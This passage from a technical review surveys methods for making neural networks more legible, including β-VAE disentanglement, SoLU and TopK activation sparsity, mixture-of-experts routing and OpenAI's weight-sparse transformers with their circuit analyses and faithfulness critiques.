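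On real laboratory videos of falling objects, four observers produced compositional codes in nine of ten runs, while one observer did so in two of ten. The average score was only 0.48, and accuracy on both properties was 52.8% and 50.8%, so the extra structure had little practical benefit.

These experiments show little about the agents' hidden layers, because the vision model was normally frozen. When Kaszyński trained it too, a linear probe could read elasticity from its features more accurately (R² rose from 0.953 to 0.988). But the messages became less readable. The number of compositional runs fell from 12 to 8 out of 20, and accuracy on new combinations fell from 78.0% to 67.8%.

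## Penalties on activations

Partners, resets and narrow channels shape a network's internals only indirectly. A developer could instead add a term to the loss that penalises unreadable activations. Nobody has a formula for readability, so the penalty has to target something measurable that seems related to it. Researchers have mostly tried making a layer's activations independent of one another or letting only a few neurons be active at once.

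### The β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues (2017) designed the β-VAE for the first purpose. It is an autoencoder with added noise. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ², and the program draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The decoder then reconstructs the picture from these numbers. The loss is

−E[ln p(x|z)] + β · Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

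The first term is the reconstruction error. Here x is the picture, z is the code, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original picture, and E is the average over random draws. The second term, called the KL divergence, measures how far each bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero only if every picture gets the same standard curves, in which case the code carries no information. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder, or VAE, and Higgins and colleagues raised β above 1.

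Averaged over all pictures, the KL term equals the information the code carries about the picture plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and a standard distribution in which the numbers in a code are independent. Raising β therefore pushes the numbers towards independence, but it also pushes the code to carry less information about the picture.

The reconstruction error is easy to calculate if the encoder and decoder only multiply and add. Suppose brightness contributes a variance of 10 to the pictures and size contributes 3, in units where the decoder assumes noise with a variance of 1. After training, the squared error left in each property equals β, unless β exceeds the property's whole variance, in which case the network drops that property. Both errors are 1 when β = 1, but when β = 4, the error in brightness is 4 and the code no longer contains size. As β rises,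 the network first drops properties that change few pixels, even if people care about them.

### Why pictures alone are not enough

A code is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one property of the input. Independence does not guarantee this, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Their argument has four steps:

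1. Suppose independent properties, such as size and brightness, generate the pictures, and a network has found a code with one number for each.
2. There are infinitely many ways to mix these numbers so that every new number depends on every old one, yet the new numbers are also independent and have exactly the same distribution.
3. A generator that takes the mixed numbers, undoes the mixing and then draws the picture produces the same pictures equally often.
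4. A method that sees only pictures can't tell the two generators apart. A code that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other, so the method must fail for at least one of them.

Two Gaussian variables show how the mixing works. Let z₁ be size and z₂ brightness, independent and each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new variable has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₁ minus half the variance of z₂, which is 0, so these rotated Gaussian variables are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. But making an object larger while keeping its brightness fixed now changes both numbers, so neither represents size alone. The decoder loses no information because it can undo the rotation, much as Kharitonov and Baroni's listeners could.

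The theorem also covers distributions that, unlike this pair of Gaussians, change when rotated, such as a uniform one. One can stretch each variable into a Gaussian, apply the rotation, and then reverse the stretching.

The theorem applies to methods that make no assumptions about the data or the network, and real methods always make some. In the linear example, the β-VAE's objective favors one set of axes if brightness and size contribute different variances. The β-VAE adds different amounts of noise to the two numbers, and because it can only add noise to each one separately, a rotated code would do worse. If the variances are equal, a rotated code does equally well. The assumption of separate noise therefore helps only when the properties people care about happen to differ in how strongly they affect the pixels.

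### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well such assumptions work in practice. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, to train models on seven sets of simple pictures. For each method and picture set, they tried six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each, which set the random choices made in training. They scored the resulting 12,600 models on six measures of disentanglement, using the known properties of the pictures.

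The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a favorable seed, a run with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a good penalty strength but a worse seed.

The lucky runs would also be hard to pick out without labels, because neither the reconstruction error nor the size of the penalty reliably predicted disentanglement. When Locatello and colleagues reused settings on the same dataset and with the same score used to choose them, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score also changed. The choice of score matters too, since the longer *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that different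 scores are not always consistent about what counts as disentangled.

As the penalty increased, the randomly drawn numbers generally became less correlated, as intended, but the means of their distributions generally became more correlated. This defeated the penalty's purpose, because researchers normally read the means, which don't contain the added noise. The exception was a method that penalised correlations between the means directly.

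Representations with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably help another model learn from fewer examples either. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that a β-VAE separated some properties but handled new combinations worse than an ordinary network.

A little extra information about which properties matter, which the penalty can't provide, can remove much of the ambiguity. In the example with two Gaussians, the only unknown is the angle of rotation. One picture with a known size usually leaves two possible angles, and a second picture determines which is right. In a follow-up published in 2020, Locatello and others found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the pictures were enough to select well-disentangled models, even if the labels were imprecise. Knowing which pictures share a property, or the order of frames in a video, also helps.

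### Making neurons compete

The second substitute for readability is sparsity, which doesn't require a list of properties. If only a few neurons respond to each input, each neuron might come to represent something specific.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to encourage this in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their MLP layers are ordinary layers of neurons that process each token separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

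SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to the layer's neurons. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, so a large input to one neuron suppresses the others. Inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0. Inputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2, which form a vector of the same length, become 0.5 each, a quarter of the original length. A feature spread over several neurons therefore comes out weaker, so SoLU acts as a penalty on spreading features, although it adds no term to the loss.

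To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. One neuron responded to the word "die" in German but not in English, and another responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

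In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested per model, this is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

### Features restored by normalization

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization after SoLU. Layer normalization subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. With this addition, the models had losses between 1.6 and 3, usually within 0.01 of an ordinary model's, and training was less than 1% slower.

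But the normalization also undid part of the penalty. Suppose a feature is spread over two neurons out of four. SoLU turns strong inputs of 4, 4, 0 and 0 into 1.96, 1.96, 0 and 0, and weak inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0. Normalization then turns both into 1, 1, −1 and −1. Someone looking at the neurons before normalization would see one strong pattern and one that seems negligible, yet the next layer receives the same signal from both.

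In general, normalization cancels any factor that all the neurons share, including the total by which the softmax divides each neuron's value. SoLU followed by normalization therefore gives the same output as x · eˣ followed by normalization. The function x · eˣ still favours large inputs over small ones, which creates some pressure towards one neuron per feature. But when no single neuron dominates, normalization can scale a faint pattern spread over many neurons back up to full strength.

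Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in the models. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after normalization than before. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew which activations were which, but the result is what one would expect if the network were using small activations to store other features.

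The penalty seems to have moved some of the superposition instead of removing it. Important features got their own neurons, while others moved into small activations that people tend to ignore. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU neurons could wrongly believe they had found all the features. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features they previously couldn't. They later became more pessimistic about their test, since a neuron can have a single meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

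### Allowing only a few neurons to be active

A hard limit on the number of active neurons closes this loophole. A TopK rule keeps only the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to exactly zero, so normalization can't restore them.

*Sparse Transformer* trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers and K, the number of neurons in each MLP layer that could be active for each token. The main model had 8,192 neurons per MLP layer and a K of eight. The paper measured readability by having GPT-4o-mini describe 100 randomly chosen neurons and then predict, from the descriptions alone, which new passages would activate them, where guessing would score 0.5.

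| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

Most of the gain therefore came from sparsity rather than width. The test gives more weight to strong activations, but the project also checked the effects of changing neurons. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of that probability. One of them seemed to represent hunger. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 other examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough, with a median of 12.

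The cost is width, since the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across the 35 models, the loss approximately followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. This formula comes from tiny models and simple stories, so it may not hold for large ones.

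Superposition can also move outside the neurons. Each layer adds its output to a shared vector of 256 numbers per token, which later layers read. All 8,192 neurons in an MLP layer write to this vector, so their outputs have to share space even if the neurons themselves are legible.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied the limit to the running list itself. They kept only the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 values in every layer except the last two, and phased this in over the first fifth of training. In most layers, each value responded to a narrower range of tokens than in an ordinary model. One value seemed to represent the concept of work at every depth, and amplifying it made the model write about work.

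This constraint hurt performance much more. The table shows results for 24-layer models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. ARC-Easy is a set of mostly four-option science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Values per token | Limit | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | None | 11.76 | 56.3% |
| 1,024 | 64 active | 14.96 | 30.5% |
| 2,048 | None | 9.33 | 64.1% |
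| 2,048 | 64 active | 11.63 | 32.6% |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell almost to chance, although Takahashi and colleagues write that the limit does not materially degrade performance. Matching the loss also isn't enough to preserve accuracy. In the first and fourth rows, the wider sparse model had about the same perplexity as the narrower ordinary one (11.63 and 11.76) but answered far fewer questions correctly.

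Developers can also limit attention, which normally lets each token draw on many earlier ones. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a trained language model so that each token drew on only a few others. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and its circuits had fewer intermediate parts. This makes it easier to trace where information goes, but not necessarily to understand what it means.

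### Sparse experts

Many large language models already have a form of sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers use this design because it saves compute, so any gain in legibility would require almost no extra compute.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared models of several designs, all trained on records of chess games. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that best indicated it, and averaged the accuracy of these neurons to get a coverage score. A second score measured how well the neurons together could reconstruct the board. Their own design, MoE-X, uses ReLU neurons and a router that tends to select experts with few active neurons. All the models used about the same number of weights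 per token.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GELU, a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU did worse than the ordinary model on both measures, which adds to the doubts about it. The two expert models did better without a higher loss. But coverage depends on the best neuron for each property, and these models had four times as many neurons. Yang and colleagues had already found that wider layers score higher. The extra neurons can't fully explain the improvement, though, because three designs with many tiny experts did worse than the ordinary model on both measures.

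Most of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction came from the ReLU. About 166 neurons were active on average with ReLU experts, compared with about 4,091 with GELU experts. On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for standard experts. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 22.8, but it used fewer weights per token than MoE-X.

Neurons in the experts of existing language models also seem easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. A classifier that used only one neuron usually recognised a concept better in a mixture of experts than in a dense model, and the advantage was larger when the router used a smaller share of the experts. The classifier even did better on OLMoE, which uses about a billion weights per token, than on a dense model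 from the same family that uses seven billion.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best neuron, and tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. The router had already done some of the sorting, so a person would also need to understand the router.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a trained model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average. They would fall into one group if each expert covered a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the features were random.

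Lasy and colleagues give the same explanation for this as for polysemantic neurons. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts, which can spread tokens on the same subject across several of them. Together with Herbst and colleagues' results, this suggests that sparse routing can separate features at the level of neurons while mixing them at the level of experts.

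Sparsity can also improve performance. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrank each expert to a single neuron with no activation function, and the resulting models had lower perplexity than dense models trained with the same compute. In the largest model, each token used less than 0.1% of the weights in the expert layers. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the neurons chosen for "dog" resembled those chosen for other animals, but those chosen for "wore" did not closely resemble those chosen for any related word. Schug did not compare the legibility of these models with that of a dense model. The design also selects neurons by combining two sets of scores, which Yang and colleagues suspect makes tiny experts harder to interpret.

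### Ordinary regularizers

The simplest penalty on activations, the L1 penalty, is the sum of their absolute values. Yang and colleagues tried it on their chess models but abandoned it because it was hard to tune and didn't effectively reduce the number of active neurons. One possible reason is that training can halve a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and double its outgoing ones. This halves the neuron's activation, and so its contribution to the penalty, without changing the network's output or how often the neuron is active.

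Weight decay makes this harder by penalising the larger outgoing weights. But none of these studies tested whether weight decay makes neurons more readable, and Takahashi and colleagues used the same amount for their sparse and ordinary models. The studies also didn't test dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Dropout might make neurons less readable, because a feature stored in one neuron disappears whenever that neuron is off, while a feature spread over several can survive.

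## Transformers with nearly all weights set to zero

Limiting the number of active neurons doesn't reduce the number of connections between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, only eight neurons per MLP layer could be active for a token, but each neuron still read from and wrote to all 256 numbers in the shared vector, so a full explanation of one neuron would have to cover 512 weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead, by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero.

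A layer can read a concept equally well from one number or from a mixture of several, as with Kharitonov and Baroni's rotated language, and weight decay doesn't favour either version. When nonzero weights are scarce, training favours keeping each concept in one place, because a neuron needs only one nonzero weight to read the type of a quotation mark from one number, but two to read it from a mixture of two numbers.

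### A shrinking budget

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn from Python code that larger language models wrote. Most have eight layers and a shared vector of 2,048 numbers per token, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The optimizer updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the entries furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
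3. The fraction starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about one weight in 1,000.

The first step also updates the weights that are zero, so a connection that the program has cut can return if its new value exceeds that of one it had kept.

Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. This mild limit helped, but stricter ones eventually made the models worse without making their circuits simpler. They also added a dense table of how often each token follows another, which is easy to read and means the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

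A post by one of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, explains why they chose to make the weights sparse. Other methods also encourage sparse connections between features, but setting weights to zero guarantees them. Softmax linear units leave small activations that normalization can restore, whereas a connection with zero weight transmits nothing.

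### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it must follow a variable's name with either `.add` or `+=`, and the correct choice depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

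The search keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each node an adjustable number called a mask. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the program freezes the node's activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation), so the node no longer responds to the input. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node that remains. As with discrete symbols, switching a node on or off gives no usable gradient, so the program substitutes the gradient of a smooth function.

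The program then picks the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token (e^(−0.15) = 0.86). The search has many settings, so Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with similar training losses. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The circuits also passed the reverse test, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers froze only the nodes in its circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

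### Closing a string

The simplest circuit, which predicts the closing quote of a Python string, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double, so the model has to retain the type of the opening quote through the text in between.

It does this with an attention head, a part of an attention layer that copies information from earlier tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The current token's query, multiplied by an earlier token's key, determines how heavily the head draws on that token's value. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps:

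1. One residual channel encodes single quotes and another encodes double quotes.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of quote. A second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. In a later attention layer, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The head therefore finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
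4. The copied value makes the matching closing quote more likely.

Suppose the query is always 1 and the key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening quote e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or 99.3% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.99 or −0.99, and the sign is enough to choose the right ending.

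Someone who understands this circuit can say what each part represents and what would happen if its activation changed. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions by replacing activations by hand. They also found that some, but not all, nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

### A counter that takes an average

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The circuit for this task first marks each opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a residual channel, which serves as a measure of nesting depth. A second head turns this measure into a yes-or-no decision, and the model predicts two brackets if the average is high enough.

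An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without gaining any opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat list.

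Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole model, not just the circuit, and the model did fail on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model predict two closing brackets.

This is some of the best evidence that a training pressure has made part of a network legible. The researchers read the mechanism, predicted mistakes they had not yet seen, and found them. Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long lists. This suggests they may count brackets similarly, although a different mechanism could cause the same mistake.

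Reading the circuits still took a lot of work. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, though their checks suggested these parts really were redundant.

### What they could not read

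The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses that copy to find the place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly interpretable.

They hoped that people might eventually trace circuits by following the weights, without starting from examples of a task. How hard this is depends on how many edges connect the parts of a circuit to the rest of the model:

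| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Depth of brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

They think this would be feasible for the first circuit but probably difficult for the other two. Their explanation of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 of its neurons and channels and 1,217 of its edges.

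In more complex tasks, the model often spreads a concept over several nodes that also serve other functions, though less than a dense model does. Some nodes also carry information in the size of their activation. For example, the activation that tracks bracket depth must differ between code outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. A label such as "bracket depth" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of what each level means. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

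### Wider models, simpler circuits

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss on the training data. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and lower loss.

Suppose a square matrix keeps 40,000 nonzero weights while its width doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. The average number of incoming connections per neuron falls from 20 to 10, so each neuron is easier to trace. The number of places where a weight could go also quadruples, so training can arrange the connections in more ways.

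Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale interpretable models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a model can become less legible as it learns more.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

The weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to use, as dense models of similar capability.

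A model made mostly of zeros takes a lot of computing time because graphics processors work fastest on dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either processes blocks full of zeros or uses the slower units. Training adds more computation because the optimizer also calculates updates for the weights that are zero.

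Some of this inefficiency could go away. Many neurons in the current models do nothing, and Gao and colleagues did not use specialised code for sparse matrices during training. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, developed a storage format and graphics-processor code for irregular sparsity in MLP layers, although they aimed for speed rather than legibility. But Gao and colleagues argue that even custom hardware couldn't eliminate the inefficiency, because a chip needs extra space to connect arbitrary pairs of numbers.

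They conclude that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible. Instead, they hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for mechanisms that also occur in dense models.

### Bridges to dense models

They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. Besides the usual language-modelling loss, the training has three aims:

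- The bridges should translate accurately in both directions.
- If the sparse model receives translated activations from the dense model partway through, its remaining layers should produce the dense model's predictions.
- The dense model should also produce its usual predictions when it receives translated activations from the sparse model.

Researchers can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, decide how to change it, and translate that change for the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with a channel that represents the type of quote. They gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then applied the translated change for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single quote.

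A second test changed a channel that seemed to show whether a line of code should end in a colon. This had the expected effect on the dense model, but a weaker one. The tests covered only two channels, both chosen by hand, so they show that a bridge can work but not how much of a dense model it could explain. For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception.

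### Counting what training removed

The sixteenfold reduction calls for some caution because the measure counts nonzero weights, which the training method removes. A dense model has 100 edges between ten neurons and ten channels they might read from, even if 90 of those edges barely matter. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, ten neurons and ten channels picked at random would share 0.1 edges on average.

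The search also removes nodes rather than individual edges, so it can't discard a dense model's unimportant weights between nodes it keeps. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly. Doing so in both models would give a fairer comparison.

The reduction is at least partly real, though, because the sparse circuits must still do the tasks and have fewer connections for a reader to explain. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits when counting nodes, which is less biased towards sparse models. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and compared three sparse models with a dense one. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ended in a question mark, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

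The choice of measure can reverse the result. Gao and colleagues also tested restricting every node in a circuit to two values, which would make the nodes easier to describe. Among models of the same total size, this generally worked better in those with more nonzero weights, the opposite of what they found for circuit size.

Dense models may also be less tangled than a comparison using one pruning method suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do.

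### Circuits that the search invents

A small circuit is useful only if the full model computes its answers the same way. Freezing thousands of nodes changes the inputs to the remaining ones, so the search might find a combination that gives the right answers by a method the full model doesn't use.

Drori tested this with a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The ordinary task was to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task took only about ten nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to find, but the search should not have found a small circuit for the nonsense task at all.

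Another experiment used sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The whole model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 searches, 77 succeeded, but many of those found circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

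Pruning could also change a node's meaning. In one model, a node responded positively to male names before pruning and negatively to female names afterward. In another circuit, an attention head focused on the name in the original model but spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning.

Part of the problem comes from normalization. A pruned model has smaller activations, and the final normalization scales them up, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they did in the original model. When Drori kept the original model's scale, the circuits became much larger, and performance on same-gender sentences improved in one sparse model but worsened in another.

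Drori also replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits in these experiments, but they may be less faithful. With average values, even the simple pronoun task needed a circuit of about 100 nodes.

Drori points out that these results count against the search method, not against training with sparse weights. Barez and colleagues also warn that methods that learn what to prune can depend on randomness and their settings. Gao and colleagues' bracket experiment is more convincing because they tested their predictions on the unpruned model. But they accept that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

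### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this kind of search. They tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters on text like the model's training data, rather than on one task.

Researchers set a weight in an MLP layer to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then read the text where those predictions occurred and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

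To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Write L₀ for the normal loss, L₋ for the loss without the weight, and L_f for the loss when the weight works only where rule f applies. The rule's recovery is

1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

A perfect rule has a recovery of 1, but so does a rule that applies everywhere. So they also calculated the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight working only where the rule does *not* apply. The inverse should be close to 0. The rule's score is the smaller of its recovery and 1 minus its inverse.

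Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping the weight active only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it active only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05. The score is then 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens.

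The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules did reliably well across ten new sets of text. Pythia-70m is an ordinary language model with 70 million weights.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, ten new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
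| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The order of the four models stayed the same when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on counting edges. The strictest column may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because single weights in the dense models usually have tiny effects, so their scores are noisier and less likely to pass a reliability test.

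Most of the sparse models' nonzero weights also remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but that majority includes the zeros, which do nothing. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a good rule, 99.15% of all the weights count as explained, even though 85% of the nonzero weights have no such rule.

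The rules predict when removing a weight will matter, but not what the weight does. Most of them check for certain tokens. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine incoming weights had separate rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. These rules are more detailed than the label "responds to numbers", but they don't explain what the model uses the neuron for.

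Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a "sparse reasoning core" joined to a dense output head, the part that turns the final activations into predictions. They add that this design loses less capability than making the whole model sparse. The compromise is plausible, since it would keep weights sparse in the part researchers most want to read. But the evidence for it is thin. Drori's own description is of sparse models trained alongside a dense one, with bridges between them. It mentions no dense head and reports no such comparison.

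### Starting from a dense model

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to make an existing model sparse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each number passed between them acts as a new unit that depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs.

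They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model, adjusted the remaining nonzero weights, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

| Method | Tokens of text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition only | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition and adjustment | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
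| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The decomposition reached the same loss as sparse training with 0.7% as much text, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparsely trained model barely changed performance or even improved it, while removing the decomposed model's circuits made performance worse.

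The saving is real, but these models keep about a third of their weights, while the sparsest OpenAI models from Gao and colleagues keep one in 1,000. Yan and colleagues have also applied the method to the 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, but only to a single matrix.

Their new units are not always easy to interpret either. Yan and colleagues examined six of the most important units in a circuit for comparing numbers and linked four to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two seemed to respond to syntax or names, and Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

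## A language model trained on labelled concepts

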